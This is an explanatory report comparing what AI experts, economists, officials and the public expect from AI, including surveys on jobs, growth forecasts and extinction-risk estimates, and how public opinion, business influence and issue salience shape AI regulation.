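# Elite and Public Expectations About AI, and Their Effect on Regulation

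## Who the elites are, what a gap is, and how opinion reaches law

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed human judgement, such as writing, programming or diagnosing illness. The companies that build it, the scientists who study it and the public expect different things from it, especially for jobs and safety, and want different things from government. Legislatures in North America, Europe and Asia have debated AI laws since the early 2020s, and some have passed them. Two older fields of research help explain what those legislatures do: survey research, which measures opinion, and the long-running debate in political science over whether opinion has much effect on law.

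### The groups

Elites here are people with special knowledge of AI or power over it. AI researchers in universities and companies design and test the systems. Economists study how earlier machines affected employment and wages to estimate what AI will do. Executives of banks, hospitals, shops and other firms decide whether to buy AI and whether to cut staff when they do. AI company leaders run the firms that build the models, and investors fund those firms. Elected officials write the laws, and appointed officials enforce them. The public is the adult population as a whole.

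Treating elites as one group is misleading, because knowledge and power often belong to different people and an average can hide disagreement. If four in five economists favoured a rule and four in five AI company leaders opposed it, an average of 50 percent would describe neither group. An AI researcher may understand a model very well but know no more than a newspaper reader about how labour markets adjust, while the reverse may be true of an economist. AI company leaders know the technology but also earn money from it and would bear much of the cost of regulation. Elected officials have power but often little knowledge. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before and after the chatbot ChatGPT drew a surge of public attention. Many of them felt underprepared to make decisions about AI. A majority still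 supported government oversight, Democrats more consistently than Republicans, though Republicans moved towards majority support between the two surveys.

### Four gaps, and three terms for policy

Groups can differ in four ways that headlines tend to run together. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | What differs between the groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation gap | What they think AI will do | Most economists expect AI to leave total employment about the same; most citizens expect fewer jobs |
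| Concern gap | How worried they are about a given effect | AI researchers and citizens both expect faked videos to spread, but citizens worry about it more |
| Preference gap | What they want government to do | Citizens want compulsory safety tests; executives want voluntary standards |
| Priority gap | How much the issue weighs against other issues | AI researchers put AI risk first among public problems; voters put it below prices and health care |

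Two groups can differ in one way without differing in another. A union official and an AI company leader may agree that half of all call-centre jobs will go, but disagree about whether government should slow this down. Two groups may also want the same law when only one would change its vote over it.

Safety-oriented AI policy means rules meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, such as requirements for published safety plans, incident reports, audits and independent standards. The term excludes laws on copyright or AI in hiring, though these may be good laws. Backlash means organised public opposition that aims to stop or reverse the development or use of AI, or AI-related construction. Residents who pack a planning meeting to block a data centre are part of a backlash, but someone who only tells a pollster that AI is worrying is not.

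A policy is durable if it is not repealed, overridden, postponed or left unenforced. Repeal is the most visible of these failures and perhaps the rarest. A higher level of government can override a law that has not been repealed, a legislature can delay the date on which duties begin, and an agency that is understaffed or unwilling to act can leave a rule unenforced. Durability is also separate from strength, since a law that requires very little of companies may last because nobody thinks it is worth attacking.

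### How to read the surveys

The most reliable surveys of the public use a probability sample, in which the pollster draws people at random from nearly the whole population. Many pollsters now keep a probability panel, a group they recruit by drawing addresses or telephone numbers at random and then survey repeatedly. They weight the answers, counting some people more than others, so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Cheaper surveys use volunteers who signed up online. Weighting can make volunteers resemble the population on these traits, but it cannot correct for whatever made them volunteer, and people who spend the most time online may well view AI differently.

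The margin of error measures only the error that comes from random sampling. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 2,000 people it is at most 2.2 percentage points either way, and weighting usually widens it slightly. Verasight's *Most say the gap between the public and elite is bigger* (2023), from a US polling company, gives 2.3 points for 2,000 adults. When two groups are compared, the sampling error in both affects the result. If one random sample has a margin of 2.2 points and another, of 1,000 people, has 3.1, the margin on the difference between them is about 3.8, so a three-point gap could be due to chance.

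Expert surveys need more caution. There is no register of all AI researchers, so survey teams typically compile a list, such as people who have presented papers at AI conferences, and write to everyone on it. They often report the replies unweighted because they have no population figures to weight them to. Suppose a team writes to 10,000 researchers, 1,000 answer, and 60 percent of those expect some outcome. Among all 10,000, the true share could be anywhere from 6 to 96 percent, depending on the views of the 9,000 who didn't answer. It is unlikely to be near either end, but a margin of error printed beside the 60 percent would not reflect this uncertainty. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has put the same questions to AI experts and to the public, which at least removes differences in wording from the comparison.

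The wording of a survey question matters because many people have no settled opinion to report. Zaller (1992) argues in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, a standard work in political science, that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues and instead form an answer on the spot from whatever ideas are most prominent in their minds. A question about whether government should regulate AI "to prevent disasters" makes people think of disasters, and support would probably be lower if the question said "even if this delays new medicines" instead. People can also agree with a vague statement while meaning different things by it. In the Verasight survey, two thirds of respondents agreed that political differences between the people and the elite are larger than those among the people, and 27 percent were neutral. The statement didn't define "the elite", so a respondent could have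 had senators, professors or billionaires in mind.

Polls on new technical subjects often get a high share of "not sure" answers. If 40 percent favour a rule, 20 percent oppose it and 40 percent are not sure, a campaigner can truthfully say that supporters outnumber opponents two to one, and an opponent can truthfully reply that most people do not support the rule. Middle answers create a similar problem. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, found that in two decades of US questions on government spending, between a quarter and a half of respondents chose "about the right amount", depending on the programme and the year. Some of them were close to wanting more spending, and others were close to wanting less.

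Even a gap that survives all these checks may be due to demographics. Elites tend to be richer, more educated and more often male than the population, and such people may think differently from the average citizen whatever their job. Guntermann and Lenz report in their *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior"* that Kertzer (2022) found elites and ordinary citizens held similar attitudes on foreign policy after controlling for demographic characteristics. It is unclear whether this carries over to AI, where some elites have technical knowledge that few citizens share.

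### How opinion reaches law

In the most hopeful account, opinion moves first and policy follows. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979. The two matched to a considerable degree, especially when the change in opinion was large and stable and the issue was salient, meaning that it mattered to voters when they judged politicians. Opinion also seemed to affect policy more than policy affected opinion. Page and Shapiro cautioned against concluding that American politics is fully responsive to the public. Applied to AI, the finding implies that one month of alarming polls should have little effect on policy, but several years of rising concern about an issue voters care about should produce laws.

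The best-known challenge concerns whose opinion counts. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) uses 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in US policy. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support at the middle of the income scale (average citizens) and at the 90th percentile (the affluent), counted the powerful interest groups on each side, and checked whether the change happened within four years. Each of the three predicted policy when tested alone. When all three were in one model, the influence of average citizens dropped almost to nothing, with a coefficient of 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other two held neutral, a change had about an 18 percent chance of adoption if one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45 percent if four in five did. For average citizens,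 the chance stayed near 30 percent whatever their level of support.

Much of the criticism starts from the fact that rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) examined the same 1,779 policies and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6 percent of them. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87, a difference that chance could easily produce. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens answered similar criticism in an earlier paper by the political scientist Peter Enns. Gilens argued that getting what you want is not the same as having influence, because people can win simply by agreeing with those who decide.

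Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, challenges the statistics themselves, starting with Gilens's earlier work, which used only policies on which income groups differed by more than ten points. Enns split these into policies that the affluent liked more and policies that the poor liked more. Within each set, policies with more support among the poor were more likely to be adopted. But the policies that the affluent liked more were more likely to be adopted overall and, by construction, tended to have less support among the poor. Combining the two sets therefore hides the relationship and makes the poor seem to have no influence, an example of Simpson's paradox. The 2014 model avoids this problem because it used all the policies, but its result depends on an estimate of measurement error that nobody can verify.

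Enns does not claim to have shown that policy follows the poor, because the income groups' preferences are too alike to tell from these data which group politicians follow. When Enns treated the public as one body, both public opinion and business groups predicted policy, and the difference between their effects was not statistically significant. The "affluent" in the data had a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which Enns compares to the combined earnings of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the political conclusion really changes, since influence surely rises steeply between the 90th percentile and the very top. Enns agreed that influence probably does rise that way, but replied that a study of the 90th percentile cannot show it.

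So this research does not establish that AI company leaders or investors dictate AI law. But both analyses find that organised business influences policy, and we can therefore predict that a safety rule will be harder to pass when AI companies and their trade associations unite against it than when they are divided. Gilens and Page also found a strong bias towards the status quo: changes that 80 percent of the public wanted happened only about 43 percent of the time. This bias makes a first AI safety law hard to pass, but also hard to repeal once passed, because the law is then the status quo.

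The influence of business varies by issue. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules on corporate control in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and traced managers' influence more to their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators than to campaign donations. The main finding, stated in the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that the more the public cares about an issue, the less disproportionate influence business has over its rules. For AI, the details of audit standards, reporting thresholds and starting dates are likely subjects for quiet politics, in which rules are made with little public attention, whatever polls show about regulation in general. Salience can change, though, and *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, which introduces a set of later studies, treats it as something people construct rather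 than a fixed property of an issue.

A large majority can lose on an issue of low salience, because few of its members vote on that issue. Suppose 70 percent of voters favour an AI rule and 30 percent oppose it. Only 2 percent of supporters care enough to choose a candidate on this issue, compared with 6 percent of opponents, perhaps because opponents expect to lose work or money. Supporters who vote on the issue then make up 1.4 percent of all voters, and opponents who do so make up 1.8 percent.

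Supporters: 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014, or 1.4 percent of all voters.

Opponents: 0.30 × 0.06 = 0.018, or 1.8 percent of all voters.

In an electorate of one million, supporting the rule gains a politician 14,000 votes and loses 18,000, so even an honest politician who knows the polls is safer voting against the majority. The gains would roughly equal the losses if 2.6 percent of supporters voted on the issue instead of 2 percent, which is why small changes in salience can matter more than large changes in approval. This calculation leaves out donations, party loyalty and the intensity of primary elections, all of which could change the result in either direction.

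Political elites may also shape public opinion. In Zaller's account, people differ greatly in how much attention they pay to politics, they resist a message only if they know enough to see what is wrong with it, and political elites set the terms in which the media discuss an issue. When party leaders agree, the public tends to adopt their view, and when they divide, attentive voters divide along with them. This suggests that broad agreement on AI rules could be quite fragile, since it may only reflect that the parties have not yet taken clear sides. Zaller later qualified the argument in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, where he wrote that the book had understated opinions that elites cannot easily shape and that citizens may not be able to put into words for a pollster. A translator who has lost clients to AI, for example, probably forms an opinion about it without cues from politicians.

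In Wlezien's model, the public reacts to policy as a thermostat reacts to room temperature. If P\* is the level of policy people want and P is the actual level, demand for more policy is R = P\* − P. Demand can therefore fall because people want less or because policy has increased. If voters want AI regulation at level 6 and have level 2, demand for more is 4. A new law that raises the level to 5 cuts demand to 1, even though voters still want level 6. Wlezien found this pattern in US opinion on defence spending and a set of social programmes. If the share wanting "more" AI regulation drops after a law passes, the reason may be satisfaction rather than backlash, and a repeal should push demand back up.

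Public opinion can adjust to policy only if people notice the policy. Wlezien expected this adjustment only where policy is clear and salient, and federal budgets are much easier to follow than rules on how a company reports a software incident. Press coverage can help people notice. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien explained their finding that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of which way national policy is heading. An AI law that gets no coverage should leave public demand for regulation unchanged.

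Finally, politicians who want to follow their voters may misjudge what those voters think. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) compared 3,765 surveys of American politicians from 2012 and 2014 with estimates of opinion in their districts. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they actually were, by more than 20 points on gun control. Where most constituents favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average thought their constituents opposed it by three to one. The most likely cause is that Republican citizens contacted legislators more often in those years, especially Republican legislators. *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (Pilet and colleagues, 2023) found that a majority of 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and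 Switzerland also overestimated how conservative their voters were.

The error on AI may not run in a conservative direction, because AI does not yet line up neatly with left and right. But legislators will still tend to overestimate support for whichever side writes and telephones most, which on AI could be company lobbyists in one place and angry residents in another. Researchers interviewed by the Niskanen Center in 2024 described a different error among unelected elites, a large and persistent tendency to believe that the public thinks as they do. Formal consultation should correct such errors, but *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares how the United States, Colombia and Australia asked citizens about AI policy, describes policymakers as "not really listening". Consultations also hear only from people who choose to respond, so even a government that listened carefully could misjudge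 what most voters want.

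## The same questions put to AI experts and to the public

The most detailed comparison of expert and public opinion on AI comes from two American surveys in the second half of 2024. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. The two groups differed widely on how AI would affect the country over the next 20 years, but hardly at all on whether government would regulate it enough.

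### How Pew found the two groups

The adults belong to Pew's probability panel and answered during one week in August 2024. Pew got responses from 91 percent of the panel members it invited. But many people refuse to join the panel or later drop out, so only about 3 percent of those Pew originally approached answered this questionnaire. Weighting corrects for some of that loss. The margin of error is 1.6 points.

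To survey experts, Pew's staff listed everyone who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a research meeting, to a finance summit and events on ethics and government. The list came to 8,377 people living in the United States, and the staff found email addresses for 7,933 of them. The first invitations, in August, drew very few responses. Pew waited for the academic year to begin, then rewrote the invitation and added a $25 gift card, which had raised the response rate in a trial. By the end of October, 12 percent had responded. Pew did not weight the responses, and its margin of error of 3.1 points does not account for any difference between the people who responded and the seven in eight who did not. In Pew's *Q&A* on the study, the researcher Brian Kennedy said "No" when asked whether the responses represent all AI experts.

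Most respondents were young academics. Three quarters were men, half were Asian, and 40 percent were still students. Two thirds worked at a college or university and 21 percent at a company. They are an elite because of what they know, but few of them have much power over what companies build or what legislatures pass.

### What they expected, feared and wanted

The table gives the main results, sorted by the kind of gap each question measures.

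| Question | AI experts (%) | US adults (%) | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over 20 years | 56 | 17 | Expectation |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73 | 23 | Expectation |
| AI will be good for medical care | 84 | 44 | Expectation |
| AI will be good for elections | 11 | 9 | Expectation |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39 | 64 | Expectation |
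| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62 | 33 | Expectation |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 25 | 56 | Concern |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70 | 66 | Concern |
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56 | 58 | Preference |
| Government will go too far in regulating AI | 28 | 21 | Preference |

Experts and the public differ most in their expectations about AI's effect on work and the economy. The public is most hopeful about medical care, but the share of experts who expect AI to improve it is still 40 points higher. The gap is small on elections and news, since hardly anyone in either group expects AI to improve them.

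Truck driving reverses the usual pattern. Experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer of these jobs, probably because they had a higher opinion of self-driving vehicles. Fifty-one percent of experts thought the AI of 2024 would drive people around better than a human driver, compared with 19 percent of the public. No more than 26 percent of the public thought AI would do better than people on any of the eight tasks in that set of questions. So the public's pessimism about jobs does not seem to come from a belief that AI is very capable.

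McClain and colleagues asked about ten occupations. Experts and the public were about equally likely to expect fewer jobs for cashiers, journalists and software engineers. The public was more likely to expect fewer jobs for teachers (43 percent against 31) and doctors (28 against 18), while experts were more likely to expect fewer for lawyers (38 against 23). Averaged over the ten occupations, the share expecting fewer jobs was 45 percent in both groups, which makes it harder to explain why they were 25 points apart when asked about jobs in general.

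Part of the answer may be that experts expect AI to create work elsewhere, since 19 percent of them expected more jobs overall, compared with 5 percent of the public. People asked about jobs in general may also be reporting how they feel about AI in general, and most Americans felt negatively about it. The average across the ten occupations is only a rough guide, because Pew chose the occupations and they differ greatly in size.

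The two groups' concerns followed a different pattern from their expectations. The public was far more worried than the experts about job loss and about losing human connection (57 percent against 37). Bias in AI decisions worried 55 percent of each group, and the experts were slightly more worried about inaccurate information. An expert could therefore be optimistic about AI as a whole and still want rules for particular uses.

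Sampling error alone could explain the two-point difference between the shares of experts and the public who feared too little regulation. A somewhat larger minority of experts than of the public feared too much regulation, and that seven-point difference is too big to be sampling error alone. Majorities of both groups had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (62 percent of the public and 53 percent of experts) or in companies to develop it responsibly (59 and 55 percent). One expert at a nonprofit told Pew's interviewers that the country needed limited rules to compete, but that having no guardrails at all was "wild".

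Experts and the public differ widely in their expectations about AI but only slightly in their preferences on regulation. However, the preference question asks only whether people worry more that government will go too far or not far enough, and it names no specific rule. Suppose that, on a 10-point scale of regulation, a citizen wants level 8, an expert wants level 5, and both expect government to stop at level 3. Both will answer that government will not go far enough, although they disagree about how strict the law should be. The result shows that most people in each group wanted more regulation than they expected to get, but not that the two groups wanted the same law or that either would vote on the issue.

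The agreement crossed party lines. Among Democrats and those who leaned Democratic, 64 percent feared too little regulation, as did 55 percent of Republicans and those who leaned Republican. They all answered before the 2024 presidential election, which changed the government they had been asked about.

### Who counts as an expert

Pew's overall figures for experts depend on who was on its list, because male and female experts answered differently. Among the experts, 63 percent of men thought AI would be good for the country, compared with 36 percent of women. Men were also more excited about AI in daily life (53 percent against 30) and more likely to expect that it would benefit them personally (81 percent against 64). Among the public, men were also more likely than women to expect a good effect on the country, but the gap was smaller (22 percent against 12).

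Because three quarters of the experts were men, the overall figure mostly reflects men's opinions. If half had been women, and each sex had answered as it did, the share of optimists would have been:

0.5 × 63 + 0.5 × 36 = 49.5 percent.

The gap with the public would then shrink from 39 points to about 33, so most of it would remain.

Other traits could matter too, since the experts were younger, more educated and more often Asian than the population. Among adults under 30, 21 percent expected AI to be good for the country. Among English-speaking Asian adults, the most hopeful group in the published tables, 31 percent did, which is still 25 points below the experts' 56 percent. The tables divide the public by one trait at a time, so they cannot show what young Asian men with advanced degrees think. Demographics probably explain some of the gap but seem unlikely to explain most of it, unlike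 in the foreign policy research described earlier.

Experts' answers differed most by employer on the question of trust. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at companies. The two groups were closer on AI's effect on the country, which 55 percent of university experts and 63 percent of company experts expected to be good. Only about 210 company employees took part, so chance could produce a difference of nearly eight points between the groups, but the difference on trust was 21 points. A legislator who asks experts whether companies can police themselves would probably hear more doubt from a panel of professors than from a panel of company engineers. There are too few AI company leaders for a survey like this to measure their views.

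It is also unclear why people who know more about AI tend to like it more. Many AI researchers assume people distrust AI because they do not understand it, according to a University College London survey. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, described the survey in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*. Modhvadia disagrees with the researchers and thinks people can judge what AI may do to society without knowing the technical details. In the institute's own survey of 3,513 British adults, 61 percent had heard of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but only 18 percent knew that AI could help decide who gets welfare benefits. People may therefore know little about some of the uses that affect them most, and learning about these uses would not necessarily reassure them.

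Self-interest is at least as plausible an explanation. In McClain and colleagues' data, 76 percent of experts expected AI to benefit them personally more than harm them, while 43 percent of the public expected more harm than benefit and a third were unsure. The experts may well have been right about themselves. If so, they could be optimistic about the country partly because they were generalising from their own careers, which AI was improving.

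### Two smaller comparisons

Pew's figures were still the standard ones in 2026. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses the 2024 answers to compare experts and the public on jobs, the economy and medicine. The public's answers may still be accurate. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, and was 51 percent a year later. The expert survey has no earlier or later round to compare it with, and AI has advanced a great deal since those experts replied.

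Public opinion on regulation may be less settled than the Pew result implies. The same Stanford HAI chapter cites a 2025 survey in which 41 percent of Americans said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27 percent said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. In Pew's survey of the public, 58 percent said regulation would not go far enough, 21 percent said it would go too far, and 21 percent were unsure. The surveys differ in more than their dates, so the gap does not prove that support fell. In both, more people worried about too little regulation than about too much.

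A more recent comparison found practitioners much gloomier than Pew's experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public during 2025, most of them in Europe. At the time, 83 percent of the public thought AI was harming society, compared with 46 percent of practitioners. Over the longer term, such as the next ten years, 33 percent of practitioners and 10 percent of the public expected a good effect. This 23-point gap is in the same direction as Pew's 39-point gap, and is smaller mainly because the practitioners were less hopeful.

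Loakman and Lin also asked whether companies should be allowed to train models on publicly available data without explicit consent. Ninety percent of the public and 64 percent of practitioners said no, while 4 percent of the public and 31 percent of practitioners said yes. Most people in both groups gave the same answer, as they did to Pew's question on regulation. The majorities differed more in size when the question was about a restriction that would make practitioners' own work slower and more expensive. Questions about compulsory audits or a licence to train large models might show a similar gap, but neither study asked them.

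Loakman and Lin's sample was weak. They recruited through university email lists, Reddit and a website where people exchange survey answers, and 30 percent of their "public" worked in technology. They criticise Pew for relying on a survey panel, but that panel began as a random sample, while theirs is made up of volunteers. With 76 practitioners, the margin of error would be about 11 points even if they had been chosen at random. Their study is good evidence that the gap runs in the same direction outside the United States, but it does not give a reliable estimate of the gap's size.

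*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) looked further into why the groups differ. It compared 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, with about 1,100 German adults from a commercial panel. Each person was given a random 15 of 71 short statements about the next ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs", and rated how likely each development was, how risky, how useful, and how good or bad overall. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts' average for risk was 19 and the public's was 35. For usefulness the averages were 15 and −5. For overall value they were −4 and −20, so both groups judged the average development to be bad, though the experts only slightly.

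Brauner and colleagues then estimated how each group turns perceived risk and benefit into an overall judgement:

Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

The public rates AI lower than experts do because it sees more risk and less benefit in it. The public also gives risk more weight. An extra 20 points of perceived risk lowers the overall rating by about 4 points for an expert and 7 for a member of the public. Brauner and colleagues emphasise this difference in weighting, but it accounts for almost none of the gap in average ratings. Putting the public's average risk (34.7) and benefit (−5.2) into the experts' equation gives a rating of −20.1, close to the public's actual rating of −19.7.

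Good or bad news about AI may not close the gap between experts and the public. Among the public, people who saw high risk also tended strongly to see low benefit (a correlation of −0.64, against −0.30 among the experts). A general like or dislike of AI may be shaping both ratings, in which case a single piece of good news would not change much.

### Estimates of extreme risk

The most important expectation for safety-oriented AI policy is how likely people think a catastrophe is, and the evidence on this is the hardest to compare. Pew asked how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. This seemed extremely or very likely to 35 percent of the public and 20 percent of experts, and unlikely to 18 percent of the public and 46 percent of experts. But "major harm" could mean a series of fatal car crashes or human extinction, and respondents had to decide for themselves.

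In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and Grace and colleagues published the results in 2024. One version of its question about the worst outcomes asked for the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

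The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 50 and 75 percent, the median would be 5 and the mean 16.3, and the last two answers would account for more than three quarters of the total. A campaigner who quotes "one in six" and an opponent who quotes "one in twenty" can both be citing the same survey correctly.

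*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4 percent for a version of the question that set a limit of 100 years. Another version asked researchers to suppose that AI outperformed humans at every task. In that case, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses this result to argue for a halt. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, across the versions, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

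These answers are old for a fast-moving field, but they remain the usual reference. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), which put the extinction question to 241 AI models, still used the researchers surveyed in 2023 as its human comparison.

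Newer estimates come mostly from individuals. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from people who work or have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate as under 0.01 percent.

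Averaging such figures would not give an expert view. The people who announce a number are those who have thought about the subject and want others to know their answer, and they are answering different questions. Williams's estimate, for example, assumes that governments do nothing, so a reader could accept it and still expect a much lower risk in a world with good laws. Because the figures vary, supporters and opponents of a strict bill in a legislature can each find a well-qualified witness.

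Self-selection affects surveys too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey that put a close variant of the 2023 question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. The paper attributes much of the gap between this and the researchers' 16.2 percent to who chose to come, along with a change in the wording and the two years between the surveys. A campaign group that polled its own audience could easily get a similar result and present it as public opinion.

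The Pew and AI Impacts questions would not be directly comparable even if the same people answered both on the same date. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent would probably tell Pew that it is "not too likely". The same researcher may regard 5 percent as intolerable, since a 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people means an expected loss of 400 million lives. So someone can think extinction is unlikely and still strongly support safety rules. This may be one reason why Pew's experts were so much more hopeful than the public but still wanted more regulation than they expected to see.

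The German study has the closest thing to a shared question on catastrophe. Its 71 statements included "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans", and the public rated both as more likely than the experts did. Each person saw only 15 statements, so about 25 experts rated each one, too few to say how large the difference is. The direction of the difference matches Pew's result on major harm. On this evidence, ordinary citizens are more inclined than the typical academic expert to expect a disaster, although the best-known warnings come from experts.

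Brauner and colleagues cite earlier American research in which extinction was not a prominent worry for most people, who were more concerned about concrete matters such as losing their jobs. If that still holds, extinction is a low-salience issue even among people who think it likely.

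## Forecasts of growth and jobs by economists, AI specialists and the public

Pew found that the public was far more likely than AI experts to expect fewer jobs, but it did not ask how many jobs would be lost, by when, or how capable AI would have to be. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for numerical forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities from October 2025 to February 2026. Economists and the public gave similar forecasts of growth and jobs, but disagreed sharply about some possible policy responses, especially a government job guarantee.

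### Who made the forecasts

The final sample had 69 economists, nearly all of whom had published on AI, growth or technological change. It also had 52 AI specialists, of whom 27 worked for companies that build or apply the most capable models and 25 studied AI policy at think tanks and similar organizations. The other participants were 38 "superforecasters", who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public recruited through CloudResearch Connect, a website for finding volunteers for online studies.

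None of these groups is a probability sample. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI specialists, and 147 of them, about 3 percent, finished the survey. The researchers then removed 26 who did not meet their criteria. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and few prominent people will spend that long on a survey, even at $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger, more often male and more often based in Europe than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and region. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, describes this group as "leading economists". But only two of the 69 came from the study's list of well-known names, and 37 percent had published in one of the discipline's top five journals.

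### Three scenarios and two kinds of forecast

All respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere a human can. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. The descriptions cover only what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not how many firms use it.

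Each person gave a probability for each scenario. On average, economists gave slow progress 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. The public gave rapid progress 18.1 percent, and the superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent. The AI specialists thought rapid progress only slightly more likely than the economists did, with a median of 15 percent compared with the economists' 10 percent.

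They then made two kinds of forecast. A conditional forecast supposes that one scenario has come true, for example "if progress is rapid, growth will be 3.3 percent". An unconditional forecast is a person's overall best guess, which has to allow for all three. The two are connected, because the overall guess should be roughly the average of the conditional ones, each counted according to its probability. For annual growth in the US economy in the years to 2030, the economists' median forecasts were 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 with moderate and 3.3 with rapid:

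0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent.

The economists' unconditional median was also 2.5 percent. Group medians need not match this closely, but the match shows why the rapid scenario barely changes the overall forecast. The economists gave that scenario little weight and expected only about one percentage point of extra growth even if it happened.

The table gives the median forecasts. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

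| Forecast (%) | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth to 2030, overall | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Annual growth in the late 2040s, overall | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Annual growth in the late 2040s, if progress is rapid | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Participation in 2050, overall | 58.3 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 60.0 |
| Participation in 2050, if progress is rapid | 55.0 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 57.7 |
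| Wealth held by the richest 10% in 2050, if progress is rapid | 80 | 80 | 75 | 80 |

The groups' forecasts were closest for the near future and furthest apart for growth after rapid AI progress, where the AI specialists' forecast was well above the economists'. On jobs, the public was slightly more hopeful than the economists in every scenario. No group's median forecast came near the 30 percent annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

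### How many jobs

A participation rate of 55 percent would be a large change, since the annual rate was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall to AI, reasoning that participation would drop anyway as the population ages and that the slow scenario shows by how much. In that scenario the economists' median forecast for 2050 was 59.2 percent, which is 2.8 points below the February 2026 rate of 62 percent. In the rapid scenario the fall is 7 points. The difference of 4.2 points is equivalent to about 11 million people in an adult population of about 270 million, which the researchers round down to 10 million. They add that a world with rapid AI progress would differ from one with slow progress in other ways too, so the figure is not a clean estimate of AI's effect.

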